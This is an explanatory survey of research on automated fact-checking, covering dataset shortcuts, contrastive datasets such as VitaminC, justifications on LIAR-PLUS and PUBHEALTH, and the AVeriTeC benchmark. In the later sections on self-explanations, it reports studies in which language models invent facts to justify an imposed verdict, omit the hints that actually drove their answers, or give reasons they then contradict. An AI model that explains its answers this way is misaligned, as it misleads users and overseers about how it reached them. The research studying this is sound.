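One remedy leaves the training data as it is and changes how much each example counts. Suppose that ten training claims contain "did not", and that eight are refuted and two supported. If each supported claim counts four times, the phrase goes equally with both labels and no longer helps a model guess. Real claims contain many phrases at once, so Schuster and colleagues had to find weights that work for all of them together. For each phrase *j* and label *c*, they defined the bias as the weighted share of claims containing the phrase that have that label:

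$$b_j^c=\frac{\sum_i I[w_j\in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)\,I[y_i=c]}{\sum_i I[w_j\in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)}$$

*I* is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and α is the extra weight of a training example. They then chose the weights that minimise

$$\sum_j \max_c\,(b_j^c)+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2$$

The first term is smallest when no phrase favours any label, and the second keeps the weights from growing too large. Training multiplies the model's error on each example by 1 + α. After reweighting, "did not" appeared with "refuted" 35% of the time instead of 83%, which is close to an even split among three labels.

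BERT's score rose only slightly on the new pairs, from 58.3% to 61.6%, and fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on FEVER's own. Some loss on FEVER is to be expected, since the shortcut raises scores there. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trained the verifier alongside a claim-only model, so that the verifier learned less from examples the claim-only model could already solve. Two versions of this method raised BERT's score on the Symmetric test set by 9.8 and 7.5 points.

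### Evidence that changes while the claim stays the same

The other remedy is to supply training data in which the shortcut doesn't work. Schuster and colleagues had considered it too expensive to write a large symmetric training set by hand, but Wikipedia's editors produce something similar every day. The claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was correct until July 2019, when the tennis player Simona Halep won one and editors updated her page. A verifier that uses the page should then change its verdict to false, but one that relies on the words "failed to" would have labelled the claim false even before she won.

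Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay turned such edits into a dataset called VitaminC (*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, 2021). They collected about 200 million revisions, mostly of popular articles and the pages these refer to, and used a classifier to pick out some 305,000 edited sentences that looked like changes of fact. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. Where possible, writers then composed two claims for each edit, one supported only by the old sentence and one supported only by the new sentence. For an edit that updated the number of coronavirus cases in Germany, one claim is "There have been more than 400 confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany."

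| Version of the page | Evidence | Relation to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 349 confirmed cases and 16 recoveries | Refutes |
| After the edit | 444 confirmed cases and 16 recoveries | Supports |

The writers avoided copying figures where they could. The number 400 appears in neither version, so the model can't check the claim by matching words and has to compare quantities. VitaminC also contains 163,180 pairs made by rewriting FEVER's evidence, following the method used for the Symmetric test set, for a total of nearly 489,000. A claim-only model trained on the pairs from real edits scored 50%, the same as answering "supports" every time.

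Schuster and colleagues compared verifiers trained with and without the new data. These are the results for the larger version of ALBERT, an encoder related to BERT:

| Test | Trained on FEVER | Trained on FEVER and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, accuracy | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| VitaminC's real edits, accuracy | 58.6% | 88.9% |
| Symmetric test set, accuracy | 87.1% | 94.8% |
| Claims written to fool FEVER systems, accuracy | 72.6% | 80.9% |
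| Verdict changes when the evidence is reversed | 64.6% | 90.9% |

The two verifiers perform about the same on FEVER, but the one trained only on FEVER kept its verdict about a third of the time when the evidence had changed to mean the opposite. For the smaller ALBERT, the share of verdicts that changed rose from 56% to 86%. The FEVER-only verifier also scored 87.1% on the Symmetric test set, far above BERT's score in 2019, which suggests that a stronger encoder relies less on give-away phrases even without special training.

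More examples alone do not explain the improvement. When Schuster and colleagues held the training set at 100,000 examples, scores on the Symmetric set and the adversarial claims kept rising as they replaced FEVER pairs with VitaminC pairs. Adding a large general dataset of entailment examples to FEVER helped much less.

VitaminC tests only the verifier. It pairs every claim with a relevant sentence, so a verifier could pass and still fail in a system that retrieves an outdated version of the page or figures for the wrong country. The claims are also unbalanced, since about half of those from real edits depend on a number and 15% concern COVID-19.

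### Models that ignore the claim

A verifier can also go wrong by reading the evidence and ignoring the claim, as Hansen and colleagues found with real political claims. They took 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes, another American fact-checking site. The evidence for each was the text snippets of the top ten Google results for the claim, leaving out the site that had checked it. They trained three kinds of model on the claims, on the snippets, and on both. The macro F1 scores on PolitiFact's six ratings were:

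| Model | Claim only | Evidence only | Claim and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (word counts) | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| LSTM (an older neural network) | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |

BERT did best without knowing what it was supposed to check. Adding the claim made almost no difference to the other two.

The evidence-only result is as damaging as the claim-only result. Hansen and colleagues show why with the claims "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat". A search could return the same passages for both, and a model that sees only the evidence would then have to give both the same verdict.

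The snippets must contain some sign of the label, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that a claim's truth affects what the search engine returns, though they did not establish how. One likely explanation is that searching for a well-known falsehood brings up pages debunking it. These can include other fact-checkers' articles, because the researchers removed only the site the claim came from. A model could then learn that words like "hoax" go with false ratings. Its accuracy would depend on Google's ranking, and it would have few such clues for a new rumour that nobody has debunked.

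The evidence-only result holds more strongly for some models than for others. The random forest did slightly better with both texts. BERT's score with both was close to its claim-only score and hardly dropped when the researchers removed snippets. With both texts, BERT therefore seems to have relied mostly on the claim, and it may have been poor at combining the two. All the scores are low for a six-way rating. The experiment shows that these models were not comparing claims with evidence, and that a good score on this kind of data doesn't require doing so.

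### Claim-only tests on language models

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) repeated the claim-only test on newer datasets and models in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*. They trained simple classifiers and small encoders on claims alone from four datasets. One classifier, which just adds up a weight for each word in the claim, beat random guessing by 6.5 points of macro F1 on SciFact, 13.7 on AVeriTeC, 15.0 on ClimateFEVER (claims about climate checked against Wikipedia) and 26.7 on ClimateCheck (social media posts checked against scientific abstracts). SciFact's writers took care to avoid words such as "not", which fits with its small margin. On ClimateCheck, an encoder that read only the posts labelled 61.8% of them correctly, while the top two systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, which retrieved evidence, labelled 37.0% and 39.7% correctly.

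Claim-only tests are harder to interpret with large language models, which may have memorized the answers. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models claims from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that also uses tables as evidence. The researchers did not train the models on FEVEROUS, but the models' original training text may have included it. The models correctly sorted 61% to 64% of the claims into supported and refuted from the claims alone, and 76% to 82% with the reference evidence. A large model may know the facts or have seen the claims before, so a claim-only score above chance does not prove that the dataset is flawed. It does mean that the model would have reached some of its correct verdicts without the evidence. Deng and colleagues saw signs of this inside a verifier, whose internal activity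 moved towards its claim-only state as they deleted evidence.

Claims with no published verdict make a fairer test. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) extracted claims from chatbots' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media, and had annotators check each one from scratch. GPT-5.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.549 from the claim alone and 0.770 with the passage the annotators had relied on. Four smaller open models scored between 0.444 and 0.490 from the claim alone and between 0.691 and 0.752 with the passage. Random guessing scores 0.313. So all six models in the study made real use of the evidence, at least when given the right passage.

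The open models stopped doing so when Niwa and colleagues also showed them the question and the full chatbot answer that contained the claim. The share of claims that one of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled "supported" rose from 54% to 93%, although the passages were the same and the instructions said to judge only the claim. Its macro F1 fell by half, while GPT-5.1's fell by about six points. This weakness matters in practice because an assistant that checks its own answers would normally have the whole answer in view.

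### Contrastive tests on language models

When VitaminC is scored by pairs, a verifier that ignores the evidence can never get both verdicts right, because it gives the same verdict before and after an edit. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,227 VitaminC pairs in which only a number in the evidence differs. Without special training, it got both verdicts right in 84.3% of pairs. Training on VitaminC raised this to 96.6%. For edits like the one to the German case count, even a small language model now uses the evidence most of the time.

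Ordinary training can undo this. In a 2026 experiment, Aarnes and Setty also altered the numbers in true claims from QuanTemp, a set of real claims containing numbers, so that the evidence no longer supported them. Before training on QuanTemp's original claims, Qwen3-8B recognised 62.8% of the altered claims as false. After training, it recognised only 8.7% of them, although its accuracy on the true claims rose from 86.4% to 95.8%. It had learned to confirm claims that looked like the true ones in its training data, which is the same problem found with FEVER.

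GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored about 74% on the altered claims, but this average understates their performance. It includes claims whose number the researchers had replaced with "#" symbols. The reference label for these is "false", which GPT-5.4 Pro chose in only 17% of cases. But a claim with its number blanked out is incomplete rather than false, and the models had no option to label it that way. For most other kinds of change, such as a random number or a wrong range, GPT-5.4 Pro was right 86% to 93% of the time, although it scored only 39% on a small group of claims whose value the researchers had inverted.

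A model that passes one contrastive test can still fail another. When Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B on altered claims, it became very good at spotting them, but the share of VitaminC pairs it got fully right dropped from 84.3% to 54.5%. It accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a film having "grossed more than $25 million", apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers are close. Training on both datasets together removed the trade-off.

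These contrastive tests all supply the right passage, but when the search for evidence is poor, a verifier that follows the evidence can do worse than one that ignores it. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It labelled 81.0% correctly from the claim alone, 87.3% with the reference evidence and 38.1% with passages found by simple word matching. The sample is small, and some of the errors with the retrieved passages may have been reasonable readings of useless text. Letting the model search again when it was unsure raised the score to 47.6%, still well below the 81.0% it reached from the claim alone.

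## LIAR-PLUS and PUBHEALTH: verdicts explained in written prose

A system that prints a passage under its verdict leaves the reader to work out how the passage supports the verdict. Eldifrawi and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the director of *Interstellar* was born in 1960. A summary of the evidence might give only the director's name, Christopher Nolan, and his year of birth, 1970. A fuller justification adds that 1970 is not 1960, so the claim is false.

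An extractive justification consists of sentences copied from a source, while a generated (or "abstractive") justification is new text. Copying rules out invented facts, although a poor selection of sentences can still mislead. New text can spell out a reasoning step that the source leaves out, but it can also introduce errors. The first experiments with political claims extracted justifications from explanations that journalists had already written.

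### Justifications copied from PolitiFact

In *Where is your Evidence*, Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018) created LIAR-PLUS by adding the reasoning that LIAR had left out. They extracted the closing summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which usually have a heading such as "our ruling". If an article had no summary, they took its last five sentences. They also removed the sentence that gave the verdict.

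A simple classifier that weighs individual words had an F1 score of 0.25 on PolitiFact's six ratings when given only the statement, and 0.37 when also given the justification. On the easier task of sorting statements into true and false, the justification raised the score from 0.61 to 0.67. Adding facts about the speaker as well changed neither score.

The remaining sentences can still reveal the rating. One statement, from a Florida Democratic Party advertisement, accused Rick Scott of cutting education to pay for corporate tax breaks. The classifier correctly predicted the rating, "half true", only when it had the justification, and Alhindi and colleagues point to the words "the ad exaggerates" as the clue. A model can learn to associate such words with middling ratings without checking the statement against Florida's budget.

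### Choosing sentences and a verdict together

Alhindi and colleagues gave their classifiers a justification written by a human, while Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, trained a model to generate the justification. Its input was the claim and the PolitiFact article without the closing summary, about 904 words on average. The model had to approximate that summary, which averaged 89 words in four sentences.

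PolitiFact does not mark which sentences of an article matter most, so Atanasova and colleagues had a program pick the four that best matched the wording of the human summary. These served as the correct answers in training. With 10,146 training examples, they built one model to choose sentences, another to predict the rating, and a joint model that did both and shared part of its network between the two tasks. Training the joint model minimised

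$$L=0.9\,L_{\text{explanation}}+0.1\,L_{\text{verdict}}$$

where each *L* measures the errors on one task. The unequal weights brought the two kinds of error to roughly the same scale.

Joint training raised the macro F1 of the verdicts from 0.313 to 0.323. A model that read the human summary instead of the article reached 0.443. Three annotators also ranked the explanations for 40 claims. In a separate test, pairs of annotators tried to label each claim true or false from the explanation alone.

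| Measure | Sentences from the separate model | Sentences from the joint model | Human summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the human summary (ROUGE-2) | 13.5 | 12.9 | – |
| Average overall rank (1 is best) | 2.03 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Both annotators chose the correct label | 24% | 30% | 40% |
| Both annotators found the explanation insufficient | 25% | 19% | 7% |

The labelling test measures sufficiency directly, and even the human summaries did poorly on it, perhaps partly because a "half true" statement fits neither label. The annotators' rankings agreed only weakly (0.32, where 1 is perfect), so the joint model's lead over the separate one is tentative.

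### Public-health claims with journalists' explanations

Medical vocabulary may make a health claim harder for readers to judge than a political one. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, collected 39,301 claims from fact-checking sites, news agencies and a site that reviewed health journalism. They kept 11,832 for their dataset, PUBHEALTH. Each claim has a journalist's explanation and one of four labels: true, false, mixture or unproven. One false claim links watching *Peppa Pig* to autism, and the explanation is that neither the supposed Harvard study nor its author exists.

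About a third of the claims in PUBHEALTH (4,103) are headlines from the Associated Press and Reuters. Kotonya and Toni assumed these were true and used the news summary as the explanation. Such a summary repeats the story but gives no reason for the verdict. A model may also learn to label claims "true" because they are written in a news agency's style.

To predict the label, their system picked the five sentences in the article that were closest in meaning to the claim and passed them to an encoder trained on 9,466 examples. SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, reached a macro F1 of 70.5 out of 100, compared with 63.9 for ordinary BERT. BERT scored 56.5 when given the whole article instead of the five sentences.

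A separate model wrote the explanation by summarising the article. Kotonya and Toni trained one version on general fact-checks and another on PUBHEALTH, and the second matched the journalists' wording slightly better. But the PUBHEALTH version could still produce nonsense. Given the false claim that Medicare would cover hospital patients aged 76 and older only if their primary care physician had admitted them, it wrote about patients "paying the Part B deductible" and added, "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage." The version trained on general fact-checks correctly explained that the law contained no such rule.

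### Three kinds of coherence

Because matching words reveal little about quality, Kotonya and Toni defined three properties that people or an entailment model can check:

- Strong global coherence: every sentence of the justification implies the claim.
- Weak global coherence: no sentence contradicts the claim.
- Local coherence: no two sentences contradict each other.

A justification for calling a claim false should contradict it, so they did not count that contradiction as a fault.

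An invented justification for the claim that Marsh Lane Library opened before 1950 might read: "The library admitted its first readers in March 1938. It opened its doors for the first time in June 1946." Each sentence implies the claim, so the text has both kinds of global coherence. It lacks local coherence because the dates conflict. If the second sentence were "It stands opposite the station", the text would gain local coherence but lose strong global coherence, because the library's location doesn't show when it opened.

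Strong global coherence is too strict for explanations in which two sentences support the claim only when combined, as with the director of *Legend*. Five annotators judged explanations of 25 PUBHEALTH claims and found strong global coherence in 77% of the journalists' explanations and 60% of the health-trained model's. They found weak global coherence in 98% and 77%, respectively. On the whole test set, entailment models found strong global coherence in fewer than 9% of the journalists' explanations.

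None of the properties requires a justification to be true. If the first sentence about the library gave an invented date in 1931 and no other sentence conflicted with it, the justification would still have all three properties.

### Summaries of a finished fact-check

The main objection to both systems is that they summarise an article in which a journalist had already found the evidence, weighed it and reached a verdict. A new claim has no such article, and if a search does find one, it is leaked evidence, a problem that also affects datasets built from web searches. A good summary is still useful to someone who won't read 904 words, but its quality doesn't show whether the system could have checked the claim itself. Atanasova and colleagues named explanations based on web pages as the obvious next step.

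A 2026 competition, CheckThat! Task 3, addresses half of the objection. Systems receive the documents that fact-checkers used, an average of 7.8 per claim, and write a full article with citations, but they also receive the verdict. A language model told that a claim is false can argue that it is false whatever the documents contain. In *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026) therefore instructed their model to report any conflict between the evidence and the verdict. Their system plans the article around exact quotations and writes it. An entailment model then looks for passages that support uncited sentences and removes redundant citations.

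*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes the entry that came third of nine, with an average score of 0.428 against 0.272 for the organisers' baseline. The entry improved on the baseline in citations and coverage of the evidence, but scored close to it on entailment, which compares the article with the human-written one. Adding correct citations was evidently easier than reproducing the fact-checkers' argument. According to *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), evaluators in earlier work also found that articles drafted by language models fell short of those written by experts.

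### What word overlap cannot measure

ROUGE, the usual measure of similarity to a human text, counts shared words or sequences of words. ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words. If a justification has *c* pairs, the human text has *r*, and they share *m*, the score is

$$P=\frac{m}{c},\qquad R=\frac{m}{r},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the human text is "The library opened in 1938, so the claim is true."

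| Justification | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "The library opened in 1958, so the claim is true." | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |
| "Readers were using the building twelve years before 1950." | 0 | 0 |

The false justification gets the high score because only one word is wrong. The true one gets nothing because its wording is different.

The same weakness appeared in the PolitiFact experiment, where annotators ranked the joint model's explanations higher despite their lower ROUGE scores. For a statement that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted, the separate model mostly selected text that repeated the statement. The joint model's explanation had a lower ROUGE score but included the number of cancelled trials, 699,924, which a reader needs to check the statement.

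ROUGE can't measure faithfulness either, because it compares two texts and ignores how the model reached its verdict. A model that guessed the verdict from the speaker's party would score the same as one that used the evidence, if both printed the same sentences.

### Justifications written by language models

Language models can write a justification without training on journalists' examples. *Tell Me Why* (2024) asked them to explain each PUBHEALTH claim from a summary of its context. The system in *REFLEX* (2025) retrieves no evidence and steers the explanation to agree with the verdict. This prevents an obvious mismatch between the two, but it also means that a wrong verdict comes with an explanation that supports it.

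Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested how readily a model justifies a wrong verdict. Most language models write from left to right, but LLaDA-8B, a small diffusion model, starts with blanks and can fill them in any order. Devasier could therefore set the verdict first and let the model fill in the justification around it. The model received claims from AVeriTeC along with the reference evidence.

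When the fixed verdict was wrong, 44% of the justifications contradicted it and supported the correct answer. Another 37% supported the wrong verdict with faulty logic, 13% supported it with invented facts, and the rest failed in other ways. A second language model sorted the justifications into these groups.

One claim correctly dated Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court to October 26, 2020. The evidence mentioned the confirmation but not its date. LLaDA's justification gave the date as September 26 and rejected the claim. Another claim was that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. According to the source, the territory had never been on the Security Council's agenda, but LLaDA wrongly treated this as proof that it had been removed.

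Without interference, LLaDA settled on its verdict in the first few steps, before completing the justification, even when Devasier asked for the justification first. The justification could still influence the verdict. When the model had to base its verdict on its own corrupted justifications, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it was given human-written ones. Devasier tested only this model, so the rates may not apply to larger models or ones that write from left to right.

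Developers often ask ordinary language models for the justification before the verdict, so that the model can base its verdict on the reasons. *FaithLens* (2025) found that this had little or no effect on the models' scores in a related task, detecting statements that a source does not support. The explanation may still have affected individual verdicts, because the score can stay the same if some improve while others get worse.

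A justification can also contain only true statements but leave out what decided the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which hints clearly influenced reasoning models' answers, but the models seldom mentioned the hints in their explanations. A fact-checking model could likewise reject a claim because of who made it and then cite an official statistic. The reader would see a sound argument with no sign of the bias. Explanations can also increase people's confidence in wrong answers, as *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out.

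### Scoring errors in RW-Post

People can check a written justification against the evidence it cites. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Post*, did this with social media posts that combine text and an image. Their dataset contains about 1,700 posts from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated. They compared their system, AgentFact, with an earlier system, LEMMA. Both used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 language model, and searched the web with fact-checking sites and later publications filtered out.

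Three annotators scored the output for 40 posts without knowing which system produced it. They looked for unsupported or illogical reasoning, irrelevant, misused or invented evidence, and for verdicts stronger than their support. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The reference texts are explanations that GPT-4o extracted from the Snopes articles.

| Criterion | LEMMA | AgentFact | Reference texts |
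|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning free of errors | 0.445 | 0.767 | 0.969 |
| Evidence used correctly | 0.796 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
| Verdict supported | 0.429 | 0.758 | 0.937 |

Both systems did better on their use of evidence than on the other two criteria. The sources were mostly real and relevant, but the systems often drew conclusions the sources did not support.

One post claimed that a photograph showed Bono, Paul McCartney and Freddie Mercury performing together at Live Aid in 1985. AgentFact found pages confirming that McCartney and Bono's band had each played there. It called the claim false because no page documented a joint performance. Pictures and video show that the claim was true. "Unproven" would have been the better verdict based on the text alone.

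A correct verdict can also have a poor justification. AgentFact rightly rejected the claim that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians before their execution in China, but part of its evidence was the title of a stock-photo search page about death row inmates. The human fact-checkers had found the original caption, which identified the scene as a 2004 sentencing rally of convicted criminals in Wenzhou.

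AgentFact's lead over LEMMA is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 40 posts. The scores are relevant to sufficiency but not to evidence dependence.

### Sound reasons that differ from an expert's

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) compared models' reasons with those of experts on 84 false health claims that misrepresented real studies. They split each explanation into separate arguments about what was wrong with the claim, such as a hasty generalisation from a small study. An argument passed if it matched one from the expert review, or if it was grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

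| Model | Rejected the claim after reading the study | Rejected it from memory | Arguments matching the expert's | Arguments that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 84.9% | 19.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 82.1% | 10.2% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 76.6% | 11.9% | 86.9% |

Most arguments that differed from the expert's were still valid, which is another reason not to judge a justification by its similarity to a reference text. The pass rates cover only explanations that accompanied a correct verdict. They may also be too high, because the same three models judged relevance and sufficiency, and the author who checked each argument against the study knew which model had written it.

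All three models rejected more claims from memory than after reading the study. The two conditions used different instructions, and because every claim was false, a tendency to answer "incorrect" would raise the score. Still, many of the verdicts probably didn't depend on the study, even if the arguments drawn from it were valid.

### The case for self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that models' explanations of their own answers are more informative than such failures suggest. If an explanation reflects how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. They gave other language models a question and the original model's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a slightly different question, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is the share of the possible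 improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model's explanation is unlikely to be real introspection, because the model produces it by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process worked. The paper also considers existing tests of faithfulness unsuitable, partly because a model's explanations can vary from one run to the next. Mayne and colleagues, however, found that a model's own explanations were better guides to its behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even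 when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its decisions that an outside observer lacks.

Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it preferred not to take active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it contradicted this by swerving into the men.

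The questions covered topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and most described a case with a short list of features. A fact-checking model has to weigh long documents against each other and against what it learned in training, so its explanations may be less informative about how it reached a verdict.

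## AVeriTeC: real claims and evidence from the web

Unlike the claims in FEVER, false claims that spread in public often have no page that contradicts them. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) discusses the claim that COVID-19 vaccine production might kill 500,000 sharks. Reporters would probably have covered this if it had been true, but because it was false, nobody had a reason to write that making the vaccine would leave sharks unharmed. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a mistaken belief that the vaccines used squalene, an oil from sharks. The AVeriTeC dataset, released in 2023, tests systems on claims that circulated in public, with evidence that was on the web before each claim appeared.

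### Claims that nothing contradicts directly

Glockner and colleagues use the term "global counter-evidence" for evidence that makes a claim impossible, whatever the claimant's reasons for it. FEVER's false claim that Telemundo is an English-language network is easy to refute in this way, since any accurate description of the network contradicts it. To see how often journalists have such evidence, the researchers read fact-checks of 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that depended on images, scam pages or imposter messages. Fact-checkers had refuted the other 75 as follows:

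| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the claimant's reasoning | 35 | 46.7% |
| Global counter-evidence | 20 | 26.7% |
| Showing that the claim came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| Finding no trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 | 6.7% |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | 1.3% |

For 49 of the 75 claims, the refutation works only if the fact-checker knows where the claim came from. One false claim said that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank and cash app accounts in 2022. It was based on a misreading of tax legislation that neither supported nor specifically refuted it. A verifier that compared the two would have good reason to answer "not enough information", but a fact-checker who knows that the claimant relied on this legislation can reject the claim. A system usually can't tell from the wording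 of a claim alone which document someone misread.

The sample is small and comes from two American sites, and some claims fit more than one row of the table. Even so, global counter-evidence would have to be about twice as common as it was here to cover half of the claims.

### Evidence that gives away the verdict

Once a fact-checker publishes an article about a claim, a later web search will find the counter-evidence in it. Glockner and colleagues therefore set two requirements for realistic evidence. It must be sufficient for a person to justify the verdict, and it must not contain information that existed only after someone had checked the claim. They surveyed 16 datasets, ten of which contained real misinformation, and none of the ten met both requirements. LIAR-PLUS, for example, has sufficient evidence, but it all comes from PolitiFact's fact-checks.

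They also measured the leak in MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with snippets from Google results. They searched for telltale web addresses and phrases and found leaked evidence for 69.7% of its 16,244 misinformation claims. Removing fact-checking sites would not have fixed this. For the false claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group, the evidence included a Pinterest snippet describing the story as fake news.

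A BERT model trained on MultiFC's PolitiFact claims relied heavily on such clues. When it read only the snippets, its macro F1 was 59.7 out of 100 on claims with leaked evidence and 22.1 on the rest. This probably explains much of Hansen and colleagues' finding that BERT did best on the same data without seeing the claim.

### How annotators built AVeriTeC

In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) tried to meet both requirements with 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. One annotator took the main claim from each article and added any missing context. For instance, the statement "we have 21 million unemployed" needs a country and a date. A second annotator turned the journalist's investigation into questions and answered them from web pages, with a link for each answer. Claims had between two and three questions on average. A question could have several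 answers if sources disagreed, or be marked "No answer could be found".

Annotators could use documents that the fact-check linked to, or a Google search limited to pages from before the claim, but not the fact-check itself. The date limit can let in later pages because Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong. When annotators could not date a claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later. Around 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

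A third annotator then saw only the claim with its questions and answers, chose a verdict and wrote a justification. If this verdict matched the second annotator's, the claim went into the dataset. If not, two new annotators repeated the second and third annotators' steps, and a second mismatch removed the claim. About a quarter of the claims in the dataset needed the extra round. This procedure directly tests whether the evidence is sufficient, but it guarantees only that one reader who had nothing else reached the same verdict. When new annotators researched 100 of the claims from scratch, their verdicts agreed with the originals at 0.619, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

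Readers could also use common sense to fill small gaps. If a claim puts the vaccination rate at 50% on 1 February and the evidence puts it at 33% on 31 January, the justification may be that such a jump in one day is unlikely.

AVeriTeC adds a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", to "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". It covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. A system can detect disagreement by comparing sources, but detecting cherry-picking requires judging what a fair speaker would have mentioned.

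The dataset only partly solves the problem of the shark claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that a system can ask about the claimant's reasons, because the dataset names each claim's speaker where known. But the annotators worked from finished fact-checks, so they knew which questions would lead to evidence. Google searches found useful evidence for 9 of 20 development claims when a language model wrote the questions, and for 16 when the annotators did. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, add that searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for only 6 of the 20.

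Most competitors didn't face this difficulty in full, because commercial search is expensive and the organisers of the AVeriTeC competitions supplied a knowledge store of roughly 1,000 web pages per claim. They built it partly by searching with the annotators' own questions and answers, and added the annotators' sources to make sure it was complete. They also searched for altered names, dates and events to add distractors. A system still has to find the right pages among the thousand, but people who knew the answer have already done the hardest part of the search.

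### A claim about greenhouse gases

Akhtar and colleagues illustrate the format with a claim by the American politician Morgan Griffith, dated 2 November 2020: "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years." The annotators' evidence, slightly shortened, is:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What were total gross US greenhouse gas emissions in 2007? | 7,371 million metric tons |
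| When did they drop? | In 2017 they were 6,472.3 million metric tons |
| Did they rise after 2017? | Yes. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, after three years of decline |

From 2007 to 2017, emissions fell by 898.7 million tons, or about 12%, which supports the claim. Emissions rose in 2018, which counts against the claim, at least if "previous years" means the most recent ones. The verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

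A careful reader could still argue for "supported". The 3.4% applies only to carbon dioxide, not to all greenhouse gases. Even if it applied to the whole total, emissions in 2018 would have been about 6,692 million tons, still 9% below 2007. The evidence also doesn't cover 2019, the last full year before Griffith spoke. The verdict therefore depends on how much weight to give a recent rise against a longer decline, which is a judgment that can't be made from the figures alone. Two annotators agreed on a verdict for this claim, but a system that answered "supported" would be making an understandable mistake.

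Schlichtkrull and colleagues' first system would have applied a rule to this claim. It labelled each answer as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant, and returned the fourth verdict whenever it found both support and refutation. That verdict was correct for only about 10% of the claims that received it, even when the system had the annotators' evidence. The system often mislabelled ordinary background as refutation.

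### From word overlap to atomic facts

A system can also reach the right verdict with invented evidence. An early ChatGPT model correctly supported a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens, but it cited a statement from the US Department of Agriculture that does not exist. AVeriTeC therefore gives credit for a verdict only if the evidence is good enough:

$$\text{AVeriTeC score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i=y_i\ \text{ and }\ s(\hat{E}_i,E_i)\ge t\right]$$

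As in the FEVER score, *y* is the reference verdict and *ŷ* the system's verdict for each of the *N* claims. *E* is the annotators' evidence, *Ê* is the system's, *s* measures how well the two match, and *t* is the threshold that *s* must reach (or, in 2025, exceed). Unlike FEVER, AVeriTeC also applies the evidence requirement to NEI claims, so a system must find something close to the annotators' evidence even when that evidence can't settle the claim.

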